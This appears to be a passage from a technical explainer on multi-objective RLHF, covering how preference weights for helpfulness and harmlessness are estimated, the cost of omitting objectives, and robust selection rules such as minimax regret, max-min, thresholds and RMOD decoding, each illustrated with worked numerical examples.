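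If the rewards are known, developers can avoid part of this problem. When response A leads by g_1 on helpfulness and response B leads by g_2 on harmlessness, a consistent user picks A if her helpfulness weight is above g_2/(g_1 + g_2). By varying the gaps, developers can find the share of users above any given weight, and so the average weight, without knowing who answered. But this method scales each user's weights to sum to one, so a student who needs the grant to afford college counts no more than one who is slightly annoyed to read about it.

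To test the effect of mixed data, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the HH-RLHF dataset, where annotators judged half the response pairs on helpfulness and honesty and the other half on harmlessness. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
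|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Predicts a distribution, uses its average | Both halves | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Predicts a distribution, uses its lowest 1% | Both halves | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the remedy, a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. The improvement comes from judging each response by the low end of its range, which penalises responses that are good on one objective and bad on the other. When responses are judged by their average scores instead, the model does worse than the standard one. The method doesn't require information about which objective the annotators were judging. Developers who have that information can train separate reward models and combine them explicitly.

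The more recent methods of Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) and Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) do not use one set of weights for everyone, but both need a record of who made each choice.

### An objective that nobody listed

If users also care about privacy but the developers score only helpfulness and harmlessness, no choice of the weights α_1 and α_2 is correct. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system that changes a world with L attributes, all of which people value. A resource constraint prevents the system from raising all L attributes without limit, and the system's objective includes fewer than L of them.

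"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that its objective includes.

In their example, a content recommender affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four values. Assume that none can be negative and that their squares can add up to at most 100. Total utility is then highest when each value is 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement brings those two to about 7.07 each and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. Weighting revenue and engagement unequally lowers the total further.

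The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit:

- For every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach that level is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, moving far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level. The first condition is also necessary, because without it the system can pursue some incomplete objective without limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

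Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that lower bounds often prevent the disaster, and that compactness rules out any utility function with a minimum. Rewards between 0 and B give a utility function with a minimum. If developers omit an objective whose true weight is w and keep the other weights in the right proportions, the chosen policy maximizes the rest of the sum. It can lose value only on the omitted objective, so without a KL penalty the regret is at most wB.

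A bounded loss can still leave people worse off than before, and Neth gives a condition for this. Some omitted attribute must currently be above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the current one. Suppose the recommender starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of about 17.6. No state with zero well-being can total more than 17.3, so the condition holds, and optimisation lowers the total to 14.1. As Neth points out, the argument doesn't show how soon people end up worse off.

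Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the system keeps omitted attributes constant, but this is hard to do for attributes nobody has identified. They also propose changing the objective as the world changes. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute, and people use incomplete objectives because they can't.

Another option is to limit how hard the system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that discuss this, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The KL penalty does this to some extent. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with KL divergence D from the reference model changes the expected value of any reward between 0 and B by at most B√(D/2), even if nobody has written that reward down. A divergence of 0.02 limits the change to a tenth of B, but at a divergence of 2 the limit is B, which the change could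 never exceed anyway.

### Choosing a policy for a range of weights

If developers have listed the right objectives but don't trust the estimated weights, they can choose a policy that does acceptably for a range of weights. An ordinary confidence interval may be too narrow to use as that range, because it covers only sampling error. For the user who notices harm more easily, 1,000 reports give a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.46, which excludes her true weight of 0.6. Developers also have to allow for bias. If they think the extra term for harmlessness could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4, and sampling error is negligible, her weight lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

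*Worst-case choice* picks the policy with the highest minimum value over the range of weights, and *minimax regret* picks the one with the smallest maximum regret. A fixed policy's value is linear in the weights and its regret is convex, so its lowest value and largest regret both occur at the ends of the range.

| Policy | Value at 0.3 | Value at 0.6 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
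| Open | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Even | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Guarded | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Even 5/6 of the time, guarded 1/6 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

If developers must release one of the first three policies, both rules select the even policy. Developers using the estimate of 0.4 would have chosen it too, so here the rules provide a guarantee without changing the decision. If developers can randomise, minimax regret selects the mixture in the last row. The mixture lowers the largest possible regret from 0.06 to 0.05, but it also lowers the guaranteed value from 0.60 to 0.57.

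Worst-case choice and minimax regret differ more when the zero point of a reward changes. Comparisons don't determine this zero point, so another team's harmlessness model could add 1 to every score. The lowest values in the range would then be 1.02 for the open policy and 1.00 for the even policy, both at a helpfulness weight of 0.6. Worst-case choice would switch to the open policy, which has a regret of 0.25 if the true weight is 0.3. Minimax regret would make the same choice as before, because the shift raises the values of all policies equally at every weight. Developers who learn rewards from comparisons therefore have a good reason to prefer minimax regret.

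Minimax regret needs more training, since developers have to know the best achievable value at each end of the range. With two objectives this takes two extra training runs. With more objectives, the range has corners instead of ends, and their number can grow exponentially. (MAESTRO's adversarial training applies the worst-case rule to distributions over weights, and so avoids this step.)

### Protecting the worst-served objective

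Developers who can't specify even a range can drop the weights and raise the lowest expected reward as far as possible. For Xiong and Singh this is the case p = −∞, in which the target set contains every reward vector whose entries all reach c. Let c* be the highest level that any policy can reach on all m objectives at once, after subtracting the KL penalty. Their Theorem 3.3 states that the policy closest to the target set has a lowest reward, net of the penalty, of at least

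c* − (√m + 1)|c − c*|.

1. The policy that achieves c* falls short of c by at most |c − c*| on each objective, so its distance from the target set is at most √m |c − c*|.
2. The chosen policy is at least as close, so its worst objective is at most √m |c − c*| below c.
3. Since c and c* differ by |c − c*|, adding this amount gives the bound.

Treating the two kinds of error separately gives a tighter bound. If c is too low, the chosen policy still reaches c and loses at most c* − c. If c is too high, the loss is at most (√m − 1)(c − c*), by the second step. With two objectives and an error of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.1 if c is too low and about 0.04 if it is too high, whereas the published bound is 0.24 in both cases. By this tighter bound, setting c slightly too high is safer than setting it slightly too low when there are two or three objectives.

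The guarantee holds for any user weights, but it covers only the lowest reward. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the rule often gives inefficient results overall. It would choose rewards of (0.50, 0.50) over (0.49, 0.95), giving up 0.45 on one objective to gain 0.01 on the other.

The generalised Gini welfare function is a less extreme rule. It sorts the rewards from lowest to highest and gives the lowest one the most weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the two options score 0.50 and 0.63, so the rule chooses the second. This avoids having to decide whether helpfulness matters more than harmlessness, but someone still has to choose the weights.

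Max-min RLHF, which Xiong and Singh compare with their own method, protects the worst-served group of users. For the 70% and 30% groups above, the even policy is best by this standard because it is worth 0.6 to both. But unlike protecting the worst-served objective, protecting the worst-served group requires developers to estimate weights, because they need each group's weights to calculate a policy's value to that group.

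Xiong and Singh also offer a compromise between groups, which minimises a weighted sum of the policy's distances from each group's target set, with each distance raised to the power 2q. A larger q gives more influence to the worst-served group but slows the guaranteed convergence rate, which is T^(−1/(2q)) after T rounds. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds with q = 1 and 16 times as many with q = 2. Developers must also set a weight for each group.

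### Minimum levels for the other objectives

Another way to avoid stating weights is to maximise one objective and require a minimum level on each of the others. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, applies this to language models, with thresholds that developers can adjust. The dissertation describes an iterative algorithm with closed-form updates that scales to models with billions of parameters. (The algorithm is called MOPO, which is also Xiong and Singh's name for their different, projection-based method.)

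Suppose developers maximise helpfulness and require an expected harmlessness of at least 0.5. The best choice is to use the open policy a quarter of the time and the even policy the rest, which gives expected rewards of 0.675 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. If the mixture meets the threshold, its expected harmlessness is at least 0.5 whatever the user's weights are. But for weights from 0.3 to 0.6, its largest regret is 0.11, nearly twice that of the even policy. A threshold of 0.6 would have selected the even policy alone, so the result depends heavily on the threshold developers choose.

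They can also set a threshold that no policy meets, such as 0.95 for harmlessness when the highest score is Guarded's 0.9. The guarantee applies only to the learned reward. If the harmlessness model overstates scores by 0.05, a policy that appears to score 0.5 actually scores 0.45.

### Finding the worst-case weights during decoding

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, by Son and colleagues, presents RMOD, a method that protects the worst-served objective without retraining the model. RMOD recomputes the worst-case weights for each block of text.

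The lock-picking prompt illustrates this in a simplified form, with complete replies and no KL penalty. One player chooses how often to give each reply, and an opponent chooses the weights that minimize the expected score. The refusal is worth (2, 9) and the full answer (8, 4), so answering 64% of the time gives an expected reward of about 5.8 on both objectives, and no choice of weights can lower the score. The opponent's best choice is a helpfulness weight of 0.45, the switching point, where both replies score the same.

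Balancing each prompt separately can lower the average score on both objectives. Suppose a second prompt has one reply worth (4, 8) and another worth (9, 2). Balancing this prompt separately also gives about 5.8 on each objective. A policy that always gives the full answer to the first prompt and the (4, 8) reply to the second averages 6 on both.

RMOD can only choose among responses that the model produces. If the model never writes a reply that is both helpful and harmless, RMOD can't get one by changing the decoding weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* makes the related point that RMOD plays its game against a frozen policy and doesn't change the weights used in training.

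### Do the weights come back?

These methods may only hide the weights, since thresholds and reward scales also determine how much of one objective to give up for another. The three-policy example allows us to check this. For each rule, the last column of the table gives the helpfulness weights for which a weighted sum on the original scale would rate the chosen policy best.

| Rule | Chosen policy | Equivalent helpfulness weight |
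|---|---|---|
| Worst-case choice, range 0.3 to 0.6 | Even | 0.375 to 0.571 |
| Same, with 1 added to harmlessness scores | Open | 0.571 or more |
| Minimax regret, range 0.3 to 0.6 | Even 5/6, guarded 1/6 | 0.375 |
| Protect the worst-served objective | Even | 0.375 to 0.571 |
| Same, with helpfulness scores halved | Open 55%, even 45% | 0.571 |
| Harmlessness of at least 0.5 | Open 25%, even 75% | 0.571 |

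The sceptic is right that every rule here has equivalent weights. For the threshold, this is the weight at which the choice switches between open and even.

The objection is strongest against the rule that protects the worst-served objective. Suppose we take any Pareto-optimal policy with positive expected rewards and divide each objective's scores by that policy's expected reward on it. The policy then scores 1 on every objective, and no other policy can score above 1 on all of them, so the rule chooses it. Any such policy can therefore be chosen under some choice of units, so someone who sets the units has as much control as someone who sets the weights.

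The objection is weaker against thresholds. The last two rows have the same equivalent weight but different policies, because a weighted sum at 0.571 rates every mixture of open and even equally, whereas the threshold selects one. Developers can also state some thresholds without depending on a reward model's scale, such as a limit on the share of replies to medical questions that contain a dangerous error. People can check such a limit by reading a sample of replies. They can't check a helpfulness weight of 0.571 the same way, because it doesn't imply anything as specific about the replies.
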